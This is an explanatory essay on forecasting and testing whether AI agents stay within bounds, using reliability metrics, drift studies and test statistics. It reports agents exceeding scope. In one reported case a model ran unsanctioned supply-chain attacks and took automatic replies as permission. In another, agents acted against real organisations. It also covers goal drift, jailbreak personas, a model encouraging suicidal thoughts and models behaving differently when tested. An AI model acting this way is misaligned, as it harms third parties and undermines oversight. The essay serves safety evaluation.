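Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed pairs of answers that a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated from almost identical starting points. They always took the model's highest-scoring token and changed the prompt's embedding by less than 0.001.

At first, both runs of a pair produced the same tokens. The disturbance remained in the model's internal numbers, although the measured gap sometimes shrank. Eventually it changed which token the model chose. The runs then had different text to continue from, and they separated quickly until the gap levelled off. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern. The Feynman answers look similar in their output, with 102 identical tokens before they differ.

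The gap between two runs of a language model grows in jumps, unlike in the map 4*x*(1 − *x*), where it doubles at each step on average. Because of these jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They suggest measuring the *first-divergence time* instead, which is the number of tokens until the runs first differ. An assessor could use the spread of these times as a rough prediction horizon for the exact text.

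They also found that *attention*, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens, generally amplifies differences, as do the *feed-forward* layers, which process each token separately. *Normalization* layers, which rescale the numbers, counteract this growth. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave the same results.

Limiting how far back attention could reach had an odd effect on whether and when the runs split. With a reach of one token, the disturbance could not spread, so the runs never split. With a very short reach of more than one token, they split almost at once. At intermediate lengths, the altered prompt could drop out of reach before it had changed any token, in which case the runs stayed identical permanently. With a long reach, the runs split, but later than with a very short one.

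The paper describes the model's behaviour as sensitive and bounded, like that of a chaotic system. "Bounded" here means that normalization keeps the model's internal numbers within a limited range. They stay within that range whether the model writes a command to refund $50 or $500, so boundedness gives the refund shop no assurance that its refund limit will hold. "Chaos" is also partly an analogy. The evidence about how runs separate comes from a single small model, and the paper cautions against treating measures from chaos theory as precise when they are applied to text.

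### The wording of the prompt

For years, standard tests measured how often a model was right but not how much its score depended on the wording of the questions. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) pointed out that announcements of widely used models often omitted this information too, and proposed an index of how sensitive a model is to rewordings that keep the same intent. An older measure is the *variation ratio*, the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If ten wordings of a complaint lead to seven refunds and three vouchers, the ratio is 0.3.

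Some of the early effects were large. Islam and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which adding a persona to the prompt made 13.78% of correct answers wrong, although a persona changes more than the wording. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of slightly altered prompts and sets the task of predicting which versions will work. According to the paper, language models can easily write new versions but cannot predict which will be most effective.

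*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) considers a rival explanation, that part of this sensitivity comes from how evaluators grade answers. For example, a grader might accept only the letter "B", while the model writes "B" for one wording of the question and "the second option" for another. The grader marks the second response wrong, so the model's score falls even though it chose the same option both times. An evaluator who graded by meaning would score both responses the same and find no sensitivity in this case.

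More recently, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the team tested them on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with tasks such as changing an airline booking or issuing a refund. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

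The team rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations, and compared accuracy before and after. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, because a τ-bench airline request allows few valid sequences of actions, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

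That explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks are also graded differently. τ-bench checks whether the airline's database ends up in the right state, so the phrasing of a reply cannot affect the score. GAIA compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and allows for only some differences in formatting. The drop on GAIA could therefore come partly from the grading. The study does not separate the two explanations, but regrading the same GAIA answers by meaning would help to do so.

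The rewordings also sometimes changed the task. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its rewordings asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

The score can also understate sensitivity to rewording, because it is the accuracy after rewording divided by the accuracy before, capped at 1. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten before rewording and tasks 3 to 10 after, it gets a perfect score of 1, although the result has changed on four tasks.

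### Repeating a whole task

On a long task, small differences in the text can lead to different actions. If an agent has a 95% chance of taking its usual action at each step, it follows its usual path through all 20 steps of a task in only 36% of runs. Different paths may still lead to the same result, so an evaluator has to measure results and paths separately.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, so that any variation would come from something other than sampling. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models whose providers do not let users set the temperature, so sampling may still have caused some of the variation in those models' results. On GAIA, the live web could also change between runs.

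*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent succeeds every time or fails every time. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task scores

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With four successes in five, *p* is 0.8 and the score is 0.6² = 0.36. With three, it is 0.04. With none, it is (−1)² = 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Scores from an earlier preprint may not be comparable, as its calculation contained a mistake that readers spotted.

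The formula can give different scores to agents with the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task would score 0.04 over many runs. The first agent is much easier to manage, because a team can find the tasks it fails and give those tasks to a person.

Running each task only five times makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because some tasks will have the same outcome four or five times by chance.

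The paper also has two measures of *trajectory consistency*, which compare every pair of runs of the same task. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and is 1 if both runs use the same actions in the same proportions, in any order. The second takes the number of actions you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other, divides it by the length of the longer run, and subtracts the result from 1.

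Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and pays. In a second run, it checks the identity first, then looks up the order and pays. The actions are the same, so the first measure is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three actions, so the second measure is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

Now suppose that in the second run the agent looks up the order, pays, and only then checks the identity. The scores are again 1 and 0.33, but this time the agent has broken the shop's rule. Neither measure distinguishes a harmless change of order from one that breaks a rule.

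### Low consistency and fewer violations

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. The agents were much better at repeating the same mix of actions than the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

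Rule violations fell over the same period. On τ-bench, the team used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the records of the runs for violations such as unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions granted under customer pressure. The most recent leading models had markedly fewer. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model, and serious violations were rare.

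So newer models broke fewer rules without becoming much more consistent. This is some of the best evidence that the two properties can change separately in real agents as well as in equations, though it is a trend across 15 models, not a controlled experiment. The paper suggests that developers may have trained for safety more deliberately than for consistency, but says it cannot confirm this. Twenty-six airline tasks are also too few to reveal rare violations.

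An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule. The paper describes an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. If it did this in all five runs, its outcome consistency would be a perfect 1. The team keeps safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

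In the paper, "predictability" means that an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, which differs from the sense used here. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and compared the number with the result. For a rating of 90, the score drops by 0.1² = 0.01 if the agent succeeded and by 0.9² = 0.81 if it failed.

Recent models' average confidence matched their average success more closely, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. On τ-bench, however, most models' confidence barely helped identify which runs had failed. Models report their confidence after finishing the task, so even perfectly accurate reports would not help anyone predict what the agent will do. They could help a person decide which finished cases to check, but the refund agent would already have sent the money.

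Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. They add that the language model they used as a judge may be unreliable, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Agents in real use may be less consistent than these results suggest, because operators often set the temperature above 0 to improve accuracy.

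The paper argues for measuring reliability separately because today's agents do fail, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. It accepts the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, but only for a model that never fails, since that model would also be perfectly consistent.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. The authors reply that users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose. The refund shop, for example, could ignore differences in wording, require consistent decisions where fairness calls for them, and verify directly that the identity check came before the payment in every run.

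## How AI behaviour leaves its intended bounds

The newer models that Rabanser and colleagues tested varied a great deal between runs but broke fewer rules, so variation alone doesn't explain why an agent breaks a rule. Departures from intended bounds can build up slowly during a conversation or happen from one sentence to the next. They can also begin when a model works repeatedly on its own output, when somebody changes its instructions or training, or when it pursues a task by means that nobody authorised. An assessor can forecast some of these departures much better than others.

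### Drift during a conversation

*Drift* is a gradual change of behaviour in one direction. Developers train a chat model to play a helpful character, usually called the Assistant, but the model can drift away from this character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model writes, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as itself and in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. They averaged the activations for each role. The *Assistant Axis* is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles that the model fully adopted. A reply's position on this axis is a number that is high when the model's activations resemble those of the Assistant.

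The team then used other AI models to play the user, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far from it. This happened with all three models and all three AI systems that played the user. None of these simulated users was trying to defeat the model's safety training. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama moved steadily away from the Assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

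A model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the word "drift", which suggests that each reply starts from where the last one ended, only partly fits the results. From the text of the user's latest message, Lu and colleagues could explain 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The model's position can still shift gradually over a conversation, because the user's messages are partly responses to the model. But the results suggest that a model can return to its usual character when the subject changes, which matters for bounds that a system may cross briefly.

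The researchers also tried to prevent drift by setting a floor on the position. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position and *c* is the floor, they replaced *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *c*, 0)

Suppose the floor is 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. Applying the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses to a set of hostile prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

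The floor makes part of the axis invariant but, like normalization, it confines only the model's internal numbers, not its behaviour. Around 40% of the harmful responses remained with the floor in place.

Operators can make fairly good rough forecasts of this kind of drift. The subject of a conversation indicates in advance how likely the model is to drift, and an engineer can use each message to estimate roughly where the reply will land. It is harder to predict whether that reply will break a rule, because many of the other characters the model may drift into are harmless. The study also used simulated users, though people checked that the transcripts sounded natural, and its three models are older than today's leading ones.

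Agents that work towards a goal can drift in what they do as well as in how they talk. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents using a simulated stock trader. One group of stocks serves the goal in the agent's instructions and another serves a competing goal. The agent drifts through action if, for example, it buys from the wrong group or saves money it should have invested. In some runs, the agent first has to pursue the competing goal for a while as a step towards its main one. The report then also scores drift through inaction, which occurs if the agent fails to sell the competing stocks after that phase ends.

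The refund shop could easily miss drift that happens through inaction. Its three original limits all forbid something, so a record of the agent's commands would show any breach. But if the shop adds the one-day limit for an answer from a human, the agent can break it by doing nothing. If the agent gradually stops passing on difficult claims, no forbidden command appears in the record. In the stock experiment, an assessor at least knows when to look, because the temporary phase ends at a known time.

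### Sudden switches between acceptable and unacceptable answers

A model can also give a run of acceptable answers and then abruptly switch to unacceptable ones. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a formula for when this will happen. The paper reduces the model to a single attention mechanism that chooses between two kinds of output.

Let **B** be a vector (a list of numbers) that represents acceptable output and **D** one that represents unacceptable output. When the subject is the Earth's shape, for example, **B** stands for "round" and **D** for "flat". The researchers obtain each vector by averaging the model's internal numbers for six example phrases. Each earlier piece of the conversation also has a vector, **P**. The *dot product* of **P** and **B**, written **P**·**B**, multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results.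 It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions.

At each step, attention blends the conversation so far into one vector. At a low temperature, the next output is whichever of **B** and **D** has the larger dot product with the blend. After the model has produced a **B**, each earlier piece counts in the blend in proportion to exp(**P**·**B**/*T*), where *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. Each piece therefore adds

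(**P**·**B** − **P**·**D**) exp(**P**·**B**/*T*)

to the lead that **B** has over **D**. Every new **B** output joins the conversation and changes the lead too. If **B**·**D** is greater than **B**·**B**, each one reduces the lead by the same amount. The number of acceptable outputs before the switch, *n*\*, is the starting lead divided by the loss per output, rounded up:

*n*\* = Σ (**P**·**B** − **P**·**D**) exp(**P**·**B**/*T*) / [(**B**·**D** − **B**·**B**) exp(**B**·**B**/*T*)]

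The paper illustrates this with the vectors **A** = (0.4, −0.3) for the prompt, **B** = (0.8, 0) and **D** = (0.9, 0.5), with *T* = 1 and a conversation that contains **A** twice. **A**·**B** is 0.32 and **A**·**D** is 0.21, so each **A** adds 0.11 × *e*^0.32, or about 0.151, to the lead of **B** over **D**, which starts at about 0.303. **B**·**D** is 0.72 and **B**·**B** is 0.64, so each acceptable output reduces the lead by 0.08 × *e*^0.64, or about 0.152. The lead lasts for just under two outputs, so *n*\* is 2. Adding two pieces of text with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which is closer in direction to **D** than to **B**, lowers *n*\* to 1. Adding two with (−0.2, −0.2) instead raises it to 4.

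If the prompt leans towards **D** from the start, the first output is already unacceptable. If **B**·**D** is less than **B**·**B**, each acceptable output increases **B**'s lead over **D**, and the switch to unacceptable output never happens. In the remaining case, each acceptable output brings the switch closer, although a user would probably trust the model more after a run of them.

The journal *Patterns* published the final article on 8 October 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, the formula correctly predicted the outcome in 18 of 19 cases on seven open models. In the February preprint, which covers six small models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 of 18 for predicting an immediate switch every time.

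That comparison weakens the result considerably. The preprint gives a *p*-value of 0.0007 for the 16 of 18, which is the chance that coin flips would do at least as well. But always predicting an immediate switch is right 72% of the time. If the cases are independent, a forecaster with a 72% chance of being right on each would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. So the formula may well be better than this simple rule, but 18 cases are too few to be sure.

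Both mistakes in the preprint involve negation. The sentence "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to the one for "flat", although its meaning is acceptable. A refund agent that writes "I cannot refund $500" could set off a false alarm for the same reason.

In another demonstration, the researchers asked a model the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. All the answers were acceptable in one order and none were in the other. The formula adds up its terms, so shuffling a fixed set of texts would not change *n*\*. Order can still matter in a real conversation because the model's first answer becomes part of the text that influences its second.

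In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, says that reducing such a large system to one tiny component is like explaining a car by studying one spark plug. He also objects that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, that the tests used old, basic models, and that the results don't provide significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replies that the open models have the same basic design as the leading commercial ones, and that some of those he and Huo studied have billions of parameters.

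Later work answers part of the objection. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) reports that the same formula works unchanged on a model with 12 billion parameters, and that restoring the parts the formula leaves out moves the switch by only about one step. However, the restored layers had random weights in part of that analysis, so that part doesn't show what trained layers would do. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports good agreement across models from 124 million to 12 billion parameters.

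Johnson and Huo accept that safety training can change the vectors so that **B**·**D** never exceeds **B**·**B** for a given subject, which would remove the switch, but they argue that a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring it back. Xing doubts that the formula describes trained assistants at all. Testing the formula on a current assistant, with the predictions recorded beforehand, would help settle this.

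If the formula holds up, this kind of departure would be unusually easy to forecast, because an assessor can calculate *n*\* before the switch happens. To do so, the assessor needs access to the model's internal numbers and must decide beforehand what counts as unacceptable. A shop that rents a commercial model over the internet usually lacks that access.

### Feeding a model its own output

Some agents repeatedly revise their own text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a simple version of this by asking models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon began to alternate between two similar versions, with each paraphrase resembling the one from two rounds before, even though most sentences can be rephrased in many ways.

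A deterministic map can do the same. With a multiplier of 3.2, the map from the earlier examples becomes 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), and from almost every starting point between 0 and 1, its values end up alternating forever between about 0.513 and 0.799.

To measure the pattern, the researchers compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, scaled the count to lie between 0 and 1, and subtracted the average from 1 to get a score. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that returned its input unchanged would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove that there is a cycle. The researchers therefore also compared every pair of rounds, and found that the odd-numbered versions formed one cluster and the even-numbered versions another.

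They attribute the cycle to the task being reversible, meaning that the original sentence is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it back and forth. Over the rounds, the models' predictions of the next version also became more certain, and repeated samples became nearly identical.

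The cycles persisted when the researchers chose at random among four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. They also persisted at higher temperatures, although the differences between rounds increased. But the main experiments probably made it easier for the outputs to settle into a cycle, because the researchers drew ten candidates in each round and kept only the most probable one.

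After the first few rounds, an assessor can forecast the next version fairly accurately by copying the one from two rounds ago. This regularity is harmless if the shop only wants the meaning kept, but it is a problem for a writing tool that should offer new alternatives and for any process that is supposed to end. Suppose the refund agent passes a claim to a second agent, which rewrites it and passes it back, and neither ever sends it to a person. Both agents are perfectly regular, but the customer waits longer than the shop's bound of one day.

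### Small changes to instructions or training

A short instruction can change how a model behaves on subjects the instruction doesn't mention. In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues compared models' answers to harmful questions with and without a prompt that assigned them a character likely to comply. The share of harmful answers rose from between 0.5% and 4.5% without the prompt to between 65.3% and 88.5% with it.

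People designed those prompts to defeat safety training, so a large effect is unsurprising. In another experiment, the model took on one of the 275 ordinary roles, answered an innocuous question in that role, and then received one of 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply had been near the Assistant end of the axis, and more common when it had been further away. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. The role also matters, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

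The effects of further training can spread in a similar way. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In the standard example, a model trained to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming.

One possible explanation is that the extra training changes the model's character as well as its coding habits. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training shifted a model's character along directions in its activations, often in unexpected ways. They also found that the axis has some meaning before a model learns to be an assistant. When they pushed the activations of two *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other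 helpful people. A base model can evidently produce many characters, and a little extra training might bring out a bad one. This explanation of emergent misalignment is still a conjecture, because the experiments altered prompts and activations but did not change the training.

The subject of the new training examples is a poor predictor of such a departure. If the shop trains its agent on old transcripts in which staff misled customers about postage, a team that afterwards checks only postage questions could miss a change in how the agent handles refunds. The team has a better chance of forecasting trouble after training than before it, by asking the new version about unrelated subjects or measuring whether its ordinary replies have moved along the axis. An unannounced update from the model's provider is harder to deal with, because the shop may not know there is anything to check.

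### Exceeding the authorised scope

An agent may also break a limit because that helps it finish its task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* in simulated security tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

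Before its public release, Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally detect and block this kind of activity, so the rate for the product that customers use could be much lower.

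Unclear instructions might explain some of the attacks, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If the refund agent asked to pay $350 and got the same reply, the shop would not regard the payment as authorised.

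AISI's main reservation is that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and changed their behaviour in response. This could make a model more reckless than usual, because nothing real is at stake, or more careful, because it expects to be observed.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra was generally less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules in its own tests. Both findings could be correct, because a model can obey more restrictions on average and still be worse on one kind of task, particularly with its classifiers off. The two organisations measured how often models left their intended bounds under different operating conditions, so neither rate can replace the other.

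AISI had already seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. In July, it ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that the attempts to get real people to approve malicious code failed.

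The agents had internet access to download tools. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective. The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", because the system fulfils a request in a way that its owner never expected.

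People disagreed about whether the incident could have been predicted. AISI said the agents' proactive behaviour had surprised it, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled classifiers attacked real targets.

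The disagreement is partly about the level of detail. A week before the July challenge, AISI had published the rates at which five models cheated in its security tests. It counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action that served the task as cheating, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. At those rates, about 10 to 17 of 122 runs would include a violation, and AISI found 10.

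The close match is partly luck, because the models and tasks were different and many of the earlier violations were much milder. But an assessor with those figures could reasonably have forecast that some agents would go out of scope, though it was much harder to forecast that one would attack real people. After its September tests, AISI similarly found records of earlier incidents valuable for assessing new models, but described spotting entirely new kinds of failure as an open problem.

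An operator can also put an agent outside its intended conditions by mistake. In four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models in security evaluations were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In one case, the model detected that it was online and stopped. Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

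In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI therefore had reason from its own tests to expect the model to exceed its bounds before any customer used it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The refund shop cannot isolate its agent as fully, because the agent has to be able to send money.

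## Stating the bounds and testing whether behaviour stays inside them

A verdict like OpenAI's on GPT-6.1 Astra depends on defining the authorised scope clearly enough to tell whether each action falls inside it, and on running enough tests to estimate how often the agent acts outside it.

### What a testable bound contains

The refund shop's three limits are not yet precise enough to test. They leave open whether a $60 voucher counts towards the $200, which version of the agent they cover, and how many departures are too many. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They count unacceptable processes as failures, as well as wrong outcomes, so an unauthorised action is a failure even if the customer gets the right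 refund.

A fuller version of the shop's bounds might look like this:

| Part | Refund agent |
| --- | --- |
| System | The model, instructions, temperature and payment software in use on 1 November |
| Operating conditions | English-speaking customers in the same mix as in October, including those who lie or try to trick the agent; no intruder controls the payment server |
| Horizon | One conversation of up to 60 turns |
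| Permitted actions | Refunds and vouchers worth up to $200 in total, including queued payments; no payment before the identity check is complete; access only to the account of the customer in the conversation |
| Required action | A customer with a valid claim that the agent does not settle gets an answer from a person within a day |
| Tolerated rate, by severity | Access to another account: 1 conversation in 100,000. Overpayment or skipped identity check: 1 in 10,000. Late answer from a person: 1 in 1,000 |
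| Judging | A script compares the payment and access logs with the rules; two employees decide whether a claim was valid |

The shop has to name the whole system because the same model can behave differently when its instructions or payment software change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* likewise recommends testing both the model and the overall system. If the shop changes any part, it has to decide which tests to repeat, because Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while conditions stay materially the same.

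Any rate measured from conversations depends on the mix of customers in them. If the agent overpays only customers who lie, its overpayment rate will double when the share of liars doubles, even though the agent has not changed.

Setting separate rates for different severities stops the shop from treating a $201 refund like the exposure of somebody's account. It also requires more testing, because a stricter rate takes more runs to check.

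The required action is included to catch an agent that stays safe by refusing everyone. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harm. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts only refusals, but it would fail people in a crisis.

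### Vague limits and unreliable judges

Now suppose the shop had only told the agent to "stay in scope". In one test conversation, it refunds $150 and adds a $100 voucher. In another, it looks up an order placed by the customer's husband. In a third, it promises $250 but the payment software rejects the payment. One grader might count all three as departures, and another might count none. If each kind of case turns up twice in 300 conversations, the measured rate could be anything from 0 to 2%. More conversations won't narrow that range, because the graders disagree about what the limit means.

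Judges can also disagree when they have the same written rules. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two language models label 35,005 answers to harmful requests as refusals, partial help or full compliance. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but most of those were refusals. The rate of full compliance was 8.3% (2,915 answers) when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge and 5.6% (1,955 answers) when Llama 3.1 70B was. Of the 2,915 answers that Haiku labelled as full compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals.

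According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. AI judges may also favour longer answers and models from their own developer.

Let *p* be the true rate of departures, *s* the share of departures that the judge catches and *f* the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags runs at the rate

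*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *f* is 1%, a test of 10,000 runs will produce about one real departure and 100 false alarms. Missed departures are worse for safety. If the judge reads only the agent's messages, it cannot catch an agent that writes "I've refunded $45" and sends $450. For that departure *s* is 0, so a clean record is no evidence that the agent refunds the right amount. A script that reads the payment log would catch the error every time, so the shop should save human and AI judges for questions that cannot be settled from a log.

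### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop runs 300 test conversations, judges them perfectly and finds no departures. If the runs are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. For 300 clean runs, the limit is just under 1%.

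| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Departures at that rate with 10,000 conversations a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1 every 10 days |

So even after 300 clean runs, there could still be nearly 100 departures a day. To support its limit for access to other accounts, the shop would need about 300,000 clean runs.

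The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true rate is above the limit, a test of this size has less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

If the test finds *k* departures, the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

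where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. With *k* = 0, this reduces to the formula for a clean record. One departure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that finds one departure and still wants to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 runs in total instead of 2,995.

If the team instead fixes the fault and tests again, the count of clean runs restarts from zero, because the fixed agent is a new system. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass likely. If a team tries 20 versions that all depart in 1% of conversations, and runs each 300 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a clean record.

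### When the runs don't match real use

The calculation assumes independent runs, but test suites often reuse the same scripts. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 repeats of ten scripts, and the agent either always or never departs on a given script. The shop then has only ten independent tests, and its upper limit is 26%. In less extreme cases, the shop can use a correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per script and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same script. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs count as about 44 independent runs, which gives a limit of roughly 7%.

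The tests must also contain the same mix of conversations as real use. If 2% of real customers are practised fraudsters and the test includes none, the agent could overpay half of the fraudsters in real use yet make no overpayments in the test. Its real overpayment rate would be 1%, and more tests with honest customers would not reveal it.

Longer conversations cause a similar problem. If every turn carried the same risk, a limit of 1% for 20 turns would become about 3% for 60 turns. But the risk may vary between turns, as with the forty-turn agent, which would pass every 20-turn test.

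### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced these problems before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because nobody could justify assuming that the programs fail independently.

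The refund shop has an easier target, and it can run thousands of simulated conversations at once. At a hypothetical ten cents each, 300,000 would cost $30,000. The objection to multiplying failure rates still applies if the shop uses a second agent to check the first. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running for the same time again. If the shop's assessor initially considers every departure rate equally likely, 300 clean conversations give a 50% chance that the next 300 will be clean, but only about a 3% chance that the first day's 10,000 will be. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of very high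 reliability need strong evidence from outside the tests.

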